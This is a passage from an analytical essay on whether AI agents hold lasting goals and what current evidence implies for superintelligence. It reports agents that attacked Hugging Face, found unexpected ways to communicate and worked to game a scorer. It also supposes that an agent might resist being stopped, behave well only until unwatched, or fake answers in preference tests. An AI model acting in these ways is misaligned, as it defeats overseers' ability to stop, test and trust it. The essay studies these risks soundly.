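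Zhou and Ackerman's experiment comes closer to testing for lasting goals, because it offered models something they had said they preferred as a reward for unrelated work. The models didn't respond to the reward. A better test would give an agent several unrelated jobs, each with an unmentioned opportunity to bring about the same outcome. If the agent repeatedly took that opportunity and did the jobs less well as a result, that would be good evidence of a goal that outlasts its instructions.

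A project can outlast a single agent even without such a goal. About ten hours after the message board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started it. The older agent gave the new one a file of its research, and the new agent went on to organise hundreds of others. Each of the two had only its own task to do, but the project continued because they shared the same task and notes. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report also mentions that agents had found unexpected ways to communicate in May, two months before the attack. The same training and the same kind of test could produce similar behaviour repeatedly without a plan connecting the episodes.

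Whether the agents had a lasting goal made little difference to the people who run Hugging Face, but it matters more for predicting what happens afterwards. People can stop a merely persistent agent as long as they can still end its task. An agent with a lasting goal would have a reason to prevent that, or to behave well until people stopped watching.

### From these models to a superintelligence

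The evidence is mixed on whether AI models become more consistent as they get larger or more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found that stated preferences became more consistent in more capable models, but Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement within one model family. The share of errors that were random rose with size on some tasks and fell on others. Someone could therefore support different predictions about superintelligence by choosing which trend to extend.

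Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals inconsistently. A language model moves from state to state as it produces text, and only a tiny fraction of all systems that do this steadily pursue a fixed objective. But only a tiny fraction write grammatical English either, and training easily produces ones that do. Whether training produces systems that pursue goals consistently depends on what developers select for, and they want systems that finish long and difficult tasks.

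Much of the randomness in today's AI errors may also be easy to remove. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Suppose a model's bias² is 1 and its variance is 9, so that 90% of its error is random. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.9 and the random share to 47%. Averaging a hundred cuts the share to about 8%, which leaves a much more accurate model whose remaining error is nearly all systematic. The researchers point out that agents can't average actions they can't undo. However, a planner could compare many plans before acting on one.

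The same calculation shows why muddled failures today are weak evidence that a superintelligence would be harmless. A system as unreliable as current models would struggle to convert a planet into paperclips. If it became reliable, its behaviour would depend on the systematic part, which quizzes and software repairs hardly measure.

Tests of preferences have a different weakness, because they depend on the model answering as it would act. The agents in July put enormous effort into working out how a scorer would judge them, and got it wrong. A more capable system might guess correctly and then give whatever answers its examiners hoped for. A consistent set of pleasant preferences would therefore be much less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested than if it didn't.

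Of these traits, persistence seems the most likely to carry over, since developers reward it and customers pay for it. There is much less evidence for narrowness. The models whose preferences looked most consistent had preferences about hundreds of things, and the agents that pursued one objective most relentlessly were given that objective as part of a test.
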